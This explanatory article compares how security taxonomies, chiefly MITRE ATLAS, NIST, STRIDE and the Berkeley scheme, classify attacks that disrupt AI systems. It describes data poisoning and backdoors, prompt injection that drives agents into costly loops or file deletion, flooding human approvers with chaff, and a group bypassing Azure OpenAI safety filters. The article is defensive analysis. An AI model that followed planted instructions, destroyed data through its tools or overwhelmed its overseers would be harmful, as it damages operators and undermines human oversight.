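# How Threat Taxonomies Classify Attacks That Disrupt AI Systems

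## What does it mean to disrupt an AI system, and what does a threat taxonomy do?

A disruption attack on an AI system aims to stop the system, slow it, degrade it or make it expensive to run, rather than to gain access to it or steal data from it. Security engineers describe the damage from attacks in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), a rulebook for US government bodies from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the official American definitions. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information. Integrity means that nobody changes or destroys it improperly. Availability is "timely and reliable access to and use of information". An intruder who copies a hospital's patient records breaks confidentiality. Altering the blood types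 in those records breaks integrity, and locking the staff out of them breaks availability.

Disruption is mostly a matter of availability, and two words in that definition extend it beyond whether a system is up or down. "Timely" makes a late answer a failure of availability, and "use" arguably does the same for a prompt answer that nobody can act on. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, an article for software developers, has a definition about as broad, in which available systems are ready when needed "and perform acceptably". But a bad answer can also count as a failure of integrity, and much of the disagreement between frameworks comes from that overlap.

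### Three forms of disruption

The plainest form is that the service stops. Someone floods the servers behind a bank's chatbot with requests, and customers see only error messages.

An attack can also leave a system running but make it slow or ruinously expensive. AI systems are more exposed to this than most software, because the computing power they use depends heavily on the request, and many operators pay for it by volume. If a shop leaves its chatbot open to the public over a weekend, a stranger could have it generate huge amounts of text. The chatbot would stay online, and the shop would learn of the problem only from the bill. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software risks, calls the underlying weakness "unbounded consumption". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite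 Limited Incidents*, it can lead to lost availability, unsustainable cost or theft of the model by copying its answers, so even this category covers more than disruption.

In the remaining form of disruption, the system runs on time and at its normal cost, but its output is unusable. For example, a spam filter might send half of a company's real mail to the junk folder. A monitor that checks only whether the filter is running would not detect the problem.

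### How AI systems learn, and where attackers get in

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. Developers first train it by feeding it examples and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers fit. Then they deploy it, and each run on new input is called inference. A spam filter, for example, trains on mail that people have already sorted, then classifies new messages at inference. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the NIST taxonomy of attacks on such systems, treats the two stages separately. During training, an attacker may be able to change the data, its labels, the parameters or the code. Once the model is deployed, the attacker can often change only the inputs.

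Poisoning means tampering with the data or parameters from which a model learns. It can be inexpensive. Some publishers of large training datasets distribute only a list of web addresses, so an attacker who buys one of the listed domains can replace the content there. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, often by poisoning, and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who planted backdoors in face-recognition systems, using ordinary objects such as sunglasses and earrings as triggers. An adversarial input requires no access to training. The attacker instead alters what the finished model will process, for instance by changing a stop sign just enough that the model classifies it as a speed-limit sign.

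Other attacks depend on how people build products around large language models (LLMs), the text-producing models behind chatbots. An LLM receives its instructions and the material it works on in the same stream of text. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker puts text into the input that the model then follows as an instruction. A job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to rank the applicant first. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches documents from a database when a user asks a question, and the model answers from them. For example, a financial assistant might look up a company's quarterly results before stating its income. Anyone who can edit one of those documents can influence the answers given to every user whose question fetches it.

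Many developers add a guardrail, which is a filter or classifier that blocks inputs or outputs it classifies as unsafe, such as an answer containing a customer's card number. An agent is an LLM system that takes actions through tools, often over many steps. For example, it might search for flights, compare them, fill in the booking form and pay. The system feeds the result of each step back to the model, so a malicious web page that the agent reads at the second step can change what it does at the third.

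### What a taxonomy adds to a threat model

A threat model is a structured account of what a system must protect, who might attack it, how, and with what effect. Analysts usually build one, as in Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012), by diagramming the system's processes, data stores, data flows and outside parties, then listing what could go wrong. For the spam filter, the diagram would show strangers sending mail, a filter sorting it, an archive storing the sorted mail, and a training job reading the archive every night. This makes it easy to see that strangers write part of the training data.

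Listing what could go wrong with a system is harder than diagramming it. A taxonomy, a fixed set of categories for threats or attacks, serves as a checklist for this step. Microsoft used to ask its staff to brainstorm threats and found that the exercise "works a lot better with some structure". This finding comes from the company's experience with its own method, not from a controlled comparison.

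A taxonomy also gives people who rarely talk to each other a shared vocabulary. Security engineers and machine-learning researchers developed their terms separately, and Vassilev and colleagues name the resulting differences as one reason for writing their taxonomy. Co-author Hyrum Anderson of Cisco says taxonomies are valuable because they organise what people know about attacks and make it easier to communicate and collaborate in a fast-moving field.

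Fixed categories also make counting possible. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, banned 832 accounts for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and mapped their users' actions to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Another company using the same catalogue could in principle compare its own figures with these. But counts can mislead. In OWASP's 2026 list, practitioners rank prompt injection as the greatest risk to LLM applications, yet Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not make the top ten if OWASP ranked by recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the figures would also fit if experts overrate the risk.

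### The five frameworks

Five frameworks recur in any discussion of how to classify disruption:

- STRIDE comes from Microsoft's *The Threats To Our Products*, a memo for the company's product teams, and sorts threats at the design stage into six kinds according to the property each one violates, so that denial of service, the D, is the threat to availability.
- ATT&CK is a catalogue of intruders' behaviour that MITRE, an operator of federally funded research centres in the US, publishes for people who defend computer systems, and it sorts first by tactic, which MITRE defines as the "why" of an action, and then by technique, the way the intruder carries it out.
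- ATLAS, which MITRE (2023) modelled on ATT&CK and offers to security analysts and AI developers, sorts attacks on AI systems by tactic and technique in the same way.
- The NIST taxonomy is for people who design, build, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems, and it sorts attacks first by whether the system is predictive (it labels or forecasts) or generative (it produces text, images or other content), and then by what the attacker wants to break.
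- The Top 10 for LLM Applications, which OWASP (2026) publishes for developers, architects and security teams alongside a companion list for agents, ranks ten risks by how pressing they are.

Threat taxonomies differ greatly in size and in how often they change. STRIDE has six categories. The version of ATT&CK described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business networks alone. ATLAS now changes every month, and Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit a single joint project with adding more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. The current NIST edition dates from March 2025. A recent attack may therefore have its own ATLAS entry but fit only loosely into the other taxonomies.

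### One poisoned dataset, sorted four ways

One of the oldest poisoning attacks shows why a taxonomy's choice of categories matters. Nelson and colleagues designed it in 2008 against Bayesian spam filters, which compare how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The attacker sends spam filled with many words that are common in ordinary messages. When the filter trains on these messages, correctly labelled as spam, it learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. Vassilev and colleagues list this attack among the first availability attacks on machine learning.

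Suppose the archive holds 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and the word "invoice" appears in 20 of the spam messages (2%) and 100 of the legitimate ones (10%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.2, so the word counts strongly in a message's favour. The attacker then adds 100 spam messages that all contain the word. It now appears in 120 of 1,100 spam messages, or about 11%, and the ratio rises to about 1.1. The word now counts slightly against a message, although the attacker has written less than 5% of the archive. If the same thing happens to thousands of common words at once, the filter starts sending legitimate mail to the junk folder, until it is no longer worth using.

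| Sorted by | Label for this attack | Frameworks that sort this way |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Make the filter useless | ATT&CK and ATLAS (tactics) |
| Method | Data poisoning | ATT&CK and ATLAS (techniques) |
| Property violated | Integrity of the archive; availability of the filter | STRIDE, the NIST taxonomy |
| Component hit | Training data | OWASP's list, in part |

The goal is the least certain of these labels. The attacker may want users to switch the filter off so that next month's spam gets through, or may be a competitor who wants the company to miss its customers' orders. The poisoned messages could be identical in both cases, so a defender who has only the messages must guess the goal, but labeling the method doesn't require guessing anyone's intentions.

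Sorting the attack by property gives two correct answers. An analyst who applies STRIDE to the archive will label the attack "tampering", and one who applies it to the mail service will label it "denial of service". MITRE avoids this choice because its Impact tactic covers manipulating systems and data as well as interrupting them. NIST in effect merges the first and third rows of the table by classifying attacks by the property the attacker is trying to violate. It files the spam attack under availability because the aim was to prevent use of the whole filter. The component classification depends on where the data came from. If the company had downloaded the archive from a supplier, the same messages would also be a supply-chain problem.

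Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, object to sorting attacks by objective because it produces duplicates. Model poisoning, which is tampering with a model's parameters rather than its data, has three identifiers in the NIST taxonomy. The guide sorts by technical method instead, and its one entry for data poisoning corresponds to five NIST entries and several in ATLAS, including "Poison Training Data" and "Erode Dataset Integrity". In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues deliberately list some attacks more than once because the same technique can serve different goals.

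The objection is fair for a reader who wants to learn how the attacks work. But an operator who wants to know everything that could put a service out of use has to look under many headings in a list organized by method, and Kiribuchi and colleagues have to link each attack to its effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability in a second step. The best way to classify attacks seems to depend on who is using the taxonomy. Designers have no actual attack to examine yet, but they can ask which property might fail in each part of a design. Investigators who have an intruder's actions in the logs can try to work out what each action was for.

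OWASP's list classifies risks in several different ways. Judging by the headings in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is a method of attack, sensitive information disclosure is a loss of confidentiality, and "vector and embedding weaknesses" are flaws in a component, the database that a RAG system searches. This mix does little harm in a list meant for setting priorities, but it makes availability attacks harder to count because no heading groups them together. The count would also leave out the spam-filter attack, since the list covers only applications built on LLMs.

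## How do MITRE's frameworks classify disruption?

Unlike OWASP's list, MITRE's frameworks have a category close to disruption. It is a tactic called Impact, which appears in ATT&CK, in a separate version of ATT&CK for industrial plants, and in ATLAS. Classifying an action under a tactic means judging the attacker's motive. This is easy with ransomware but often hard with AI systems, because a flood of questions to a chatbot could be an attempt to crash it, run up its owner's bill or copy the model behind it.

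### Impact in ATT&CK

MITRE's ATT&CK framework uses the Impact tactic (TA0040) for an adversary who is trying to "manipulate, interrupt, or destroy your systems and data". Its techniques "disrupt availability or compromise integrity", which are two of the three security properties. Stealing data belongs to a separate tactic, Exfiltration (TA0010). In the earlier example of a hospital's patient records, an investigator would classify copying the records as Exfiltration, and altering the blood types or locking the staff out as Impact.

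Before the two ATT&CK releases of 2026, Impact held 15 techniques. Five of them bear most directly on AI systems:

- Network Denial of Service (T1498) uses up the bandwidth that connects a service to its users. The attacker either sends the traffic directly or sends requests to other people's servers with the victim's address forged as the sender, so that all the replies go to the victim.
- Endpoint Denial of Service (T1499) exhausts the machine or program that provides the service, or exploits a bug to crash it again and again.
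- Data Destruction (T1485) usually means overwriting files, because ordinary delete commands often remove only the pointer to a file and leave its contents recoverable. In cloud storage, an intruder can instead change the rules on how long to keep files, so that the storage system deletes everything by itself.
- Data Manipulation (T1565) changes data in storage, in transit or at the moment a program displays it, in order to influence a decision or hide what the intruder is doing.
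- Resource Hijacking (T1496) puts the victim's computers or accounts to work for the attacker, which may slow the victim's own services as a side effect.

An attack on a chatbot's computing power fits best under Endpoint Denial of Service. One of its sub-techniques, Application Exhaustion Flood, covers repeated requests to features that need a lot of computing. Nearly every request to a product built on a large language model uses such a feature, whereas a shop's search page might have only one or two.

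MITRE describes only two of the 15 techniques, Data Manipulation and Defacement, in terms of integrity. Nearly all the others make something unavailable, though sometimes only in a broad sense. For example, MITRE classifies Financial Theft (T1657), which covers extortion and fraud, as Impact because the thief profits "at the expense of the availability of these resources for victims". This makes some sense, because victims no longer have money that was stolen but still have data that was copied.

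The industrial version of the tactic (TA0105), however, includes theft. One of its 12 techniques is Theft of Operational Information, such as copying a plant's design documents, which MITRE describes as one of the more specific goals an attacker might have. This version is also more precise about disruption. Denial of View means that operators temporarily cannot see the state of their plant. Loss of View means that they stay blind until someone goes to the equipment and restarts it, and Manipulation of View means that their screens show false readings. A matching set of techniques covers control of the plant. ATLAS does not distinguish temporary failures from lasting ones, although doing so would be useful for AI systems, because a flooded chatbot recovers when the flood stops, while a poisoned model stays poisoned until someone retrains it.

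### What ATLAS changes

In the July 2026 release of the ATLAS data file (MITRE, 2026), the Impact tactic (TA0011) links to its ATT&CK counterpart and has nearly the same definition. The one substantial addition in ATLAS is that the adversary may be trying to "erode confidence in" AI systems and data.

The addition makes sense because even a good model makes some mistakes when nobody is attacking it, so its users have to trust that the mistakes are rare enough. For example, an attacker could make a hospital's model miss a few obvious tumours on scans without interrupting or destroying anything. If the radiologists respond by rechecking every scan, the model no longer saves them time, and the hospital has little reason to keep using it.

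ATLAS records which tactics a technique serves separately from the technique's description, and a technique can serve more than one. In the July 2026 release, nine techniques and ten sub-techniques stand under Impact. Six of the nine describe ways to disrupt an AI system or to disrupt other systems through one:

- Denial of AI Service (T0029)
- Erode AI Model Integrity (T0031)
- Cost Harvesting (T0034)
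- Spamming AI System with Chaff Data (T0046)
- Erode Dataset Integrity (T0059)
- Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0101)

The other three, Evade AI Model (T0015), External Harms (T0048) and Machine Compromise (T0112), are broader and need not involve disruption. ATLAS puts less emphasis on outages than ATT&CK does. Most of the six are about wasted money, wasted working hours or output that people stop trusting.

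None of the nine ATLAS entries has a cross-reference to an ATT&CK technique, although MITRE provides them for many other ATLAS entries, including phishing and the use of stolen accounts. A security team that has logged a flood against its chatbot under ATT&CK's Endpoint Denial of Service must read the ATLAS descriptions to find the equivalent. MITRE also added AI-focused techniques to ATT&CK in October 2026, so the division between the two catalogues is changing.

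ATLAS arranges its 16 tactics roughly in the order of an intrusion, from reconnaissance to Impact. Many disruption attacks skip most of that sequence. An intruder who wants to wipe a company's servers must first find a way in, gain permissions and move between machines, and defenders may notice any of these steps. An attacker can flood a public chatbot with only the access that every customer has, so defenders may get no warning before the damage starts.

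### The six disruptive techniques

MITRE's Denial of AI Service entry covers attackers who flood an AI system with requests to slow it or shut it down. MITRE considers AI a good target because models often depend on specialised computing hardware that is expensive and scarce within the system, so this hardware is the first part to overload. The entry also covers single requests that require large amounts of useless computation, which can disrupt a system without a flood.

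Cost Harvesting means driving up the victim's spending on AI in order to cause financial harm. MITRE considers it especially relevant to cloud services that charge by use. In March 2026 it divided the technique into three sub-techniques:

- Excessive Queries (T0034.000) are large numbers of ordinary, cheap requests.
- Resource-Intensive Queries (T0034.001) are a smaller number of requests that each need a lot of computation, for example because they are very long, demand very long answers or require complicated reasoning. They include "sponge examples", which researchers design to maximise a model's energy use and delay.
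- Agentic Resource Consumption (T0034.002) applies to agents. The attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, and the agent then makes needless tool calls, repeats work or delegates tasks to itself in a loop.

In the agent version, the attacker might never send the system a request. The attacker can instead hide instructions in a web page, and when somebody else's agent visits the page, the agent's owner pays for every step that follows.

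Spamming an AI system with chaff data wastes analysts' time. The attacker feeds a detection system material that sets off false alerts, which analysts then have to check. The term "chaff" comes from the metal strips that aircraft drop to fill an enemy's radar with false targets. If an analyst takes five minutes to check each alert, an extra 300 false alerts a day create 25 hours of work, or about a full working day for three analysts. The model may still be performing as its developers intended. ATT&CK includes a similar technique, Email Bombing (T1667), in which the attacker buries a person's real messages under thousands of others.

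MITRE has extended the chaff entry to agents. Many companies require a person to approve an agent's riskier actions, and an attacker can generate more approval requests than the reviewers can handle. The attack exploits human approval, which ATLAS recommends as a defence for agents. In that recommendation, MITRE acknowledges the burden of extra approvals and suggests that minor, repetitive actions need little oversight, while serious ones may need several approvers. That would also help against this attack, as long as the attacker can only trigger minor actions.

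Two entries concern the quality of models and datasets. Erode AI Model Integrity covers adversarial inputs that degrade a model's performance over time until the people using it lose confidence. MITRE points out that the victim then bears the expense of both trying to fix the system and doing by hand the work it was meant to automate. Erode Dataset Integrity covers attacks that corrupt part of a dataset, which makes it less useful, reduces its users' trust in it, and forces them to spend time and money on corrections.

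Corrupting a small part of a dataset can make all of it unusable for a while. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 labelled scans and an attacker changes the labels on 1,000 of them. The hospital still has 99,000 correct labels but doesn't know which ones they are. If it has no clean backup and checking a scan takes two minutes, finding the bad labels could take more than 3,300 hours. A tactic that covers both integrity and availability suits this attack because the breach of integrity also makes the dataset unavailable for its purpose.

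Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation is different because the attacker uses the AI system to cause the damage. If an agent has a tool that can delete or overwrite files, an attacker who can influence the agent can get it to use that tool on the company's data. MITRE took much of the entry's wording from ATT&CK's Data Destruction. The agent may keep running at its normal speed and cost during the attack, so the entry doesn't help an operator learn how someone could stop the AI system. It is probably the place to start for an operator who wants to know what the system could be used to disrupt.

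### Disruptive methods under other tactics

MITRE lists some methods of disruption under tactics other than Impact. It places Training Data Poisoning (T0020) under Persistence, which covers keeping a foothold in a system after events such as a restart or a change of password. MITRE notes that poisoned data can still affect a trained model after the data is gone. The placement fits a backdoor well because a backdoor gives the attacker a lasting way to control the model, but it fits the 2008 attack on spam filters less well because that attacker has no foothold to keep.

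An analyst would need at least two ATLAS entries to describe the spam attack fully: Training Data Poisoning for the method and, most likely, Erode AI Model Integrity for the result. The second entry fits slightly loosely, because its description refers to adversarial inputs and doesn't mention training. Erode Dataset Integrity would be a better choice if the attacker's real aim was to spoil the mail archive.

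The same separation of method and result affects attacks that raise a model's running costs. In Modify AI Model Architecture (T0018.001), an attacker adds pointless operations to a model so that every run needs more computation. MITRE lists this technique under Persistence and AI Attack Staging, the tactic for preparing an attack. It lists Craft Adversarial Data (T0043), which can include designing inputs that maximise energy use, only under AI Attack Staging. These placements are reasonable for an investigator reconstructing an intrusion step by step, but an operator listing all the attacks that could make the service slow or expensive won't find them all in the Impact column.

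### How strong is the evidence for each technique?

In September 2025, MITRE began grading ATLAS techniques by maturity, meaning the level of evidence that someone has used them. The lowest of the three grades, Feasible, means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Demonstrated and Realized indicate stronger evidence. For example, researchers built a test program that passed commands and stolen data through the public web pages of the AI assistants Grok and Microsoft Copilot, and MITRE grades that technique as Demonstrated. Copying a model by collecting its answers counts as Realized, and ATLAS includes a case in which companies did this to a commercial rival.

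| ID | Technique | What suffers first | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0029 | Denial of AI Service | Speed and uptime | Demonstrated |
| T0031 | Erode AI Model Integrity | Quality of the output | Realized |
| T0034 | Cost Harvesting, with its three sub-techniques | The owner's budget | Feasible |
| T0046 | Spamming AI System with Chaff Data | Staff time | Feasible |
| T0059 | Erode Dataset Integrity | Usefulness of the data | Demonstrated |
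| T0101 | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Files the agent can reach | Realized |
| T0015 | Evade AI Model | Correct recognition of an input | Realized |
| T0048 | External Harms | People and organisations | Realized |
| T0112 | Machine Compromise | The computer that runs the AI | Demonstrated |

Only two of the six disruptive techniques are rated Realized, and neither involves slowing a service or raising its costs. Cunningham and Dotter mention that ATLAS now has a maturity filter. A company that used it to show only Realized techniques would not see Denial of AI Service or Cost Harvesting.

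Cost Harvesting's grade of Feasible, the lowest in ATLAS, is probably weak evidence that nobody has done it, partly because the grades can lag behind events. ATLAS also grades phishing with deepfakes, which are synthetic voices or videos of real people, as Feasible. Yet MITRE's description of that technique reports extensive campaigns against real victims and refers to a scam that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million.

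Evidence of disruption is also likely to be scarcer than evidence of theft, partly because much of what ATLAS records comes from researchers who attack products to expose weaknesses. They can safely show that a chatbot leaks data by making it leak some of their own, but taking down a live service or multiplying its running costs would hurt the owner and its customers. MITRE advises red teams, the testers a company authorises to attack its systems, to run destructive or high-cost tests in isolated environments. Such tests may well have happened without producing a public case study. Victims may also mistake the cause of a huge bill for a bug or a busy month.

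The grades also don't measure frequency or damage. One well-documented incident is enough to show that attackers have used a technique, and more incidents would not raise the grade. A defender setting priorities would have to estimate frequency and damage separately.

### Stolen accounts and a large bill

One case behind a Realized grade comes close to being an attack on cost. MITRE describes it, like all ATLAS case studies, as a chain of steps, each with its own tactic and technique. A group called Storm-2139 built a software tool for using generative AI services without authorisation and set up servers so that other people could use it. It collected customers' exposed login credentials from public sources and used them to get into accounts on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Then it bypassed the service's safety filters and sold access. The buyers made abusive images, including sexual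 images of celebrities who had not consented.

The chain ends with two steps under Impact, both types of External Harms. The abusive images count as Societal Harm. The owners of the stolen accounts suffered Financial Harm (T0048.000), presumably because they were liable for the charges.

MITRE distinguishes Cost Harvesting, in which attackers want to cause financial harm, from resource hijacking, in which they want the computing power for themselves. Storm-2139's activity fits resource hijacking because the group and its customers wanted the images, though it could look exactly like Cost Harvesting to an account owner whose bill strangers had run up. ATT&CK has a Resource Hijacking technique, with a sub-technique for cloud services. ATLAS mentions resource hijacking to distinguish it from Cost Harvesting, but has no technique of that name under Impact. Analysts who use ATLAS therefore have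 to record the harm that followed and the steps that led to it, without a label for the hijacking itself.

### Denial of service or cost harvesting?

The overlap between Denial of AI Service and Cost Harvesting is harder to resolve. Both entries cover floods of requests and inputs that waste computation. They differ mainly in the attacker's purpose, which is to degrade or stop the service in Denial of AI Service and to cause financial harm in Cost Harvesting. MITRE blurs even this difference by listing delays and unavailability among the possible results of Cost Harvesting.

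In a simple example of the difficulty, customers send a company's chatbot 100 requests a second, the most it can handle, and an attacker adds another 400. If the company has a fixed number of machines and serves requests at random, 80% of customers' requests fail. Many cloud systems, however, automatically rent extra machines when traffic rises. With such a system, the company would have about five times as many machines and about five times the bill, and customers might notice nothing. The attacker does the same thing in both cases, perhaps without knowing how the company has set up its servers.

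So neither the traffic nor its effect reveals the attacker's purpose with certainty. A ransom note would, and traffic that stays just below the alarm threshold for weeks would suggest that the attacker is trying to run up the victim's bill, because a crashed service stops generating charges. In many cases, the defender will have no such evidence.

The same problem affects the grades. MITRE grades Denial of AI Service as Demonstrated but Cost Harvesting as only Feasible, along with its sub-techniques for excessive queries and resource-intensive queries. Yet together these two sub-techniques cover the same floods and wasteful inputs as Denial of AI Service. Perhaps researchers have shown that they can slow a real service this way, but not that they can run up a bill. Even so, a company that pays by use shouldn't take much comfort from the lower grade, because the demonstrated action is the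 same.

Having both entries is still useful because a company that watches only for outages will miss an attack that raises its costs without causing one, and a separate entry for cost prompts it to set a spending alert. However, the distinction would be more reliable if it were based on the effect on the victim, which the victim can observe, instead of the attacker's intent.

For choosing a defence, it is more useful to know whether an attacker sends many requests that need little computation or a few that need a lot than to know which label applies. Limiting the number of requests per user works against the first kind of attack but does little against the second, as MITRE acknowledges in its advice on such limits. In July 2026 MITRE added a separate recommendation to limit what each request or agent task can consume, for example by capping answer length, running time, the number of tool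 calls and the money spent. These caps protect against requests that need a lot of computation, whether the attacker wants to cause an outage or a large bill.

### Theft under Impact

External Harms fits Impact's definition less well than the other entries do. It covers harm outside the AI system, and one of its five sub-techniques is AI Intellectual Property Theft (T0048.004). Stealing a model or its training data is a breach of confidentiality, so one would expect it under Exfiltration.

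In practice, MITRE classifies such a theft twice, as in its case study of three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. According to MITRE, the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send more than 16 million queries to Anthropic's Claude, then trained their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. MITRE classifies collecting the answers as Extract AI Model, under Exfiltration, and acquiring Claude's abilities at a fraction of the development cost as AI Intellectual Property Theft, under Impact. The case study lists two more Impact steps for the harm that the copied models might do because they lack Claude's safeguards.

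One argument for this is that extraction describes an action, while the Impact entry describes the victim's resulting economic loss. But nothing in the case study suggests that Claude became slower or less accurate, or that the campaign aimed to raise Anthropic's costs. The case also shows that the number of queries reveals little about the type of attack. An analyst who saw only the total might suspect an attempt at Denial of AI Service or Cost Harvesting, although the average was fewer than 700 queries per account.

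People also use the tactic mostly for External Harms. Seven consecutive case studies in the July 2026 file, CS0056 to CS0062, contain ten steps under Impact. Eight are External Harms or one of its sub-techniques, one is Evade AI Model and one is Machine Compromise. None of the six disruptive techniques appears. The sample is small, and five of the seven cases are demonstrations by researchers, who have the reasons already mentioned to avoid disruption. But anyone who counted the Impact steps in these cases to measure how often attackers disrupt AI systems would get a misleading answer.

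Machine Compromise means taking over a computer through the AI software on it, for instance by gaining control of an agent that has permission to run commands. MITRE says this lets the attacker steal credentials, take data and keep access to the machine. This adds to the confusion because these are steps toward a goal, and disruption is only one possible goal.

### When evasion counts as Impact

Evade AI Model means giving a model an input that it fails to recognise correctly. ATLAS lists it under three tactics. It counts as Initial Access when, for example, someone uses a deepfake to get past a face-recognition login, and as Defense Evasion when malware gets past an AI-based scanner. It counts as Impact when the error itself causes the harm, as when a car reads an altered stop sign as a speed limit sign.

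The three labels at least show that the technique's meaning depends on its purpose. They match ATT&CK less closely than they used to, because MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic in April 2026 and ATLAS still had the undivided tactic in July.

MITRE uses the Impact label in an ATLAS case study of Google Photos. Researchers from Skyld searched the Android app for its AI models and extracted the files. They intercepted the encrypted ones after the app had decrypted them. With a full copy of a model, an attacker can test altered images offline until one fools it. The case study's Impact step is that such images "could be used to evade or otherwise degrade" the app's detection of faces and objects. The researchers carried out the extraction, but the degradation is a prediction, so a step listed in an ATLAS case did not necessarily occur.

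Because of the word "degrade", this case also resembles Erode AI Model Integrity. MITRE says attackers can design adversarial inputs for either technique. The two seem to differ in scale and purpose, since evasion needs only one input to succeed, while erosion needs enough failures for people to lose confidence in the model. Someone who alters a single stop sign to cause a crash is evading the model. If the same person alters signs all over a city until the carmaker withdraws the feature, that looks like erosion, although each sign works in the same way. ATLAS sets no threshold for how many failures count as erosion, and a single fatal crash might be enough to make the carmaker withdraw the feature.

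## What do machine-learning researchers and NIST mean by an availability attack?

If an attacker makes a model err so often that people stop using it, an analyst using ATLAS would most likely record the attack as Erode AI Model Integrity. Machine-learning researchers have called this an availability attack for about twenty years. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) used the term this way in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, which included an early taxonomy of attacks on learning systems. They were mostly thinking of security systems, such as spam filters and intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic for signs of a break-in.

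A security filter makes a false negative when it lets something hostile through and a false positive when it blocks something harmless. A false positive from a spam filter keeps a real message from its reader, so describing many such errors as a loss of availability made sense. The term is harder to apply to a model that doesn't block anything, such as one that labels photographs.

### The Berkeley taxonomy

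Barreno and colleagues sort attacks along three axes:

- Influence is about whether the attacker changes the training. A causative attack does so through some control over the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves the training alone and looks for weaknesses in the finished model, for example by probing it.
- Security violation is about the damage. An integrity attack gets hostile inputs classified as normal. An availability attack produces so many mistakes of both kinds that the system is "effectively unusable".
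- Specificity runs from targeted attacks, which concern one input or a few, to indiscriminate attacks, which concern a very broad class of inputs.

Four years later, *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) kept the axes but redefined availability attacks as those that "cause denial of service, usually via false positives". The definition now depended mainly on the kind of error the system made rather than the number of errors, as it had in 2006. The later paper also ties each violation to a goal of the defender. The integrity goal is to keep attackers away from the system's assets, and the availability goal is to stop them from interfering with normal operation. A virus author attacks integrity by trying to get a virus past a scanner, while a merchant attacks availability by getting a competitor's web traffic blocked as a supposed intrusion.

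The axes are independent, so they produce eight classes. Barreno and colleagues illustrate all eight with attacks on a spam filter:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Mistrain the filter to pass one particular spam message | Mistrain the filter to block one particular message |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Mistrain it to pass any of several spam messages | Mistrain it to block normal mail broadly |
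| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one chosen spam message | Flood one person's inbox |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Disguise any spam message | Flood any of several inboxes |

In a simple causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the harmless-looking "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that considers only individual words would treat the two messages alike. If it learns that the harmless message is legitimate, it is more likely to let the sales pitch through later.

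The two floods are the only attacks in the availability column that a network engineer would recognise as attacks on availability. They are also the part of the taxonomy that changed most. In 2006, the exploratory availability class consisted of finding inputs that the model misclassifies, which does not by itself make anything unavailable.

### The same error rate, two different attacks

Suppose a filter receives 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and normally sorts them all correctly. One attacker gets 300 spam messages through, while another gets 300 legitimate messages blocked.

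| | Integrity attack | Availability attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spam delivered | 300 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Legitimate mail blocked | 0 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Total error | 300 of 2,000, or 15% | 300 of 2,000, or 15% |
| What the user finds | An inbox of 1,300 messages, 23% of them spam | A junk folder of 1,300 messages, 23% of them real |

An operator who tracked only overall accuracy would see it fall to 85% in both cases, but the attacks would affect users differently. If deleting a spam message takes five seconds, users would spend 25 minutes deleting the spam let through by the integrity attack. After the availability attack, checking the whole junk folder at the same speed would take nearly two hours, and users would have to know that something was missing. If they didn't, the harm would depend on what the 300 messages were.

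Barreno and colleagues handle this difference with a cost function, which assigns a number to each combination of an input, its true label and the filter's label. The function assigns high costs to false negatives in an integrity attack and to false positives in an availability attack. For simplicity, they assume that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. That is often roughly right, though a spammer probably gains much less from a delivered message than its readers lose.

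The availability attack in this example fits the 2010 definition better than the 2006 one, because it involves only false positives and whether the filter is "effectively unusable" is a matter of judgement. Many people would keep a filter that missed three in ten spam messages, but few would keep one that hid three in ten real ones. A 15% error rate can be a nuisance or a disaster depending on which messages the filter misclassifies, which is a good reason for the later wording, at least for filters.

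### The dictionary attack on SpamBayes

The Berkeley group tested the idea on SpamBayes, a popular statistical spam filter. In their 2008 attack, the source of the earlier "invoice" example, spam full of ordinary words trains the filter to treat those words as signs of spam. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues report in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that the attack can make the filter useless even if the attacker has access to only 1% of the training messages (for example, 100 out of 10,000).

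The Berkeley group called this a dictionary attack. The attacker doesn't need to know what mail the victim expects, because enough common words will overlap with almost any message. In the Berkeley taxonomy, it is a causative, indiscriminate availability attack.

Nelson and colleagues also demonstrated a focused attack, which stops the victim from receiving one specific email. A company bidding for a contract might use it to keep a rival's offer from the buyer. This attack would be much harder to notice because the rest of the buyer's mail could arrive normally.

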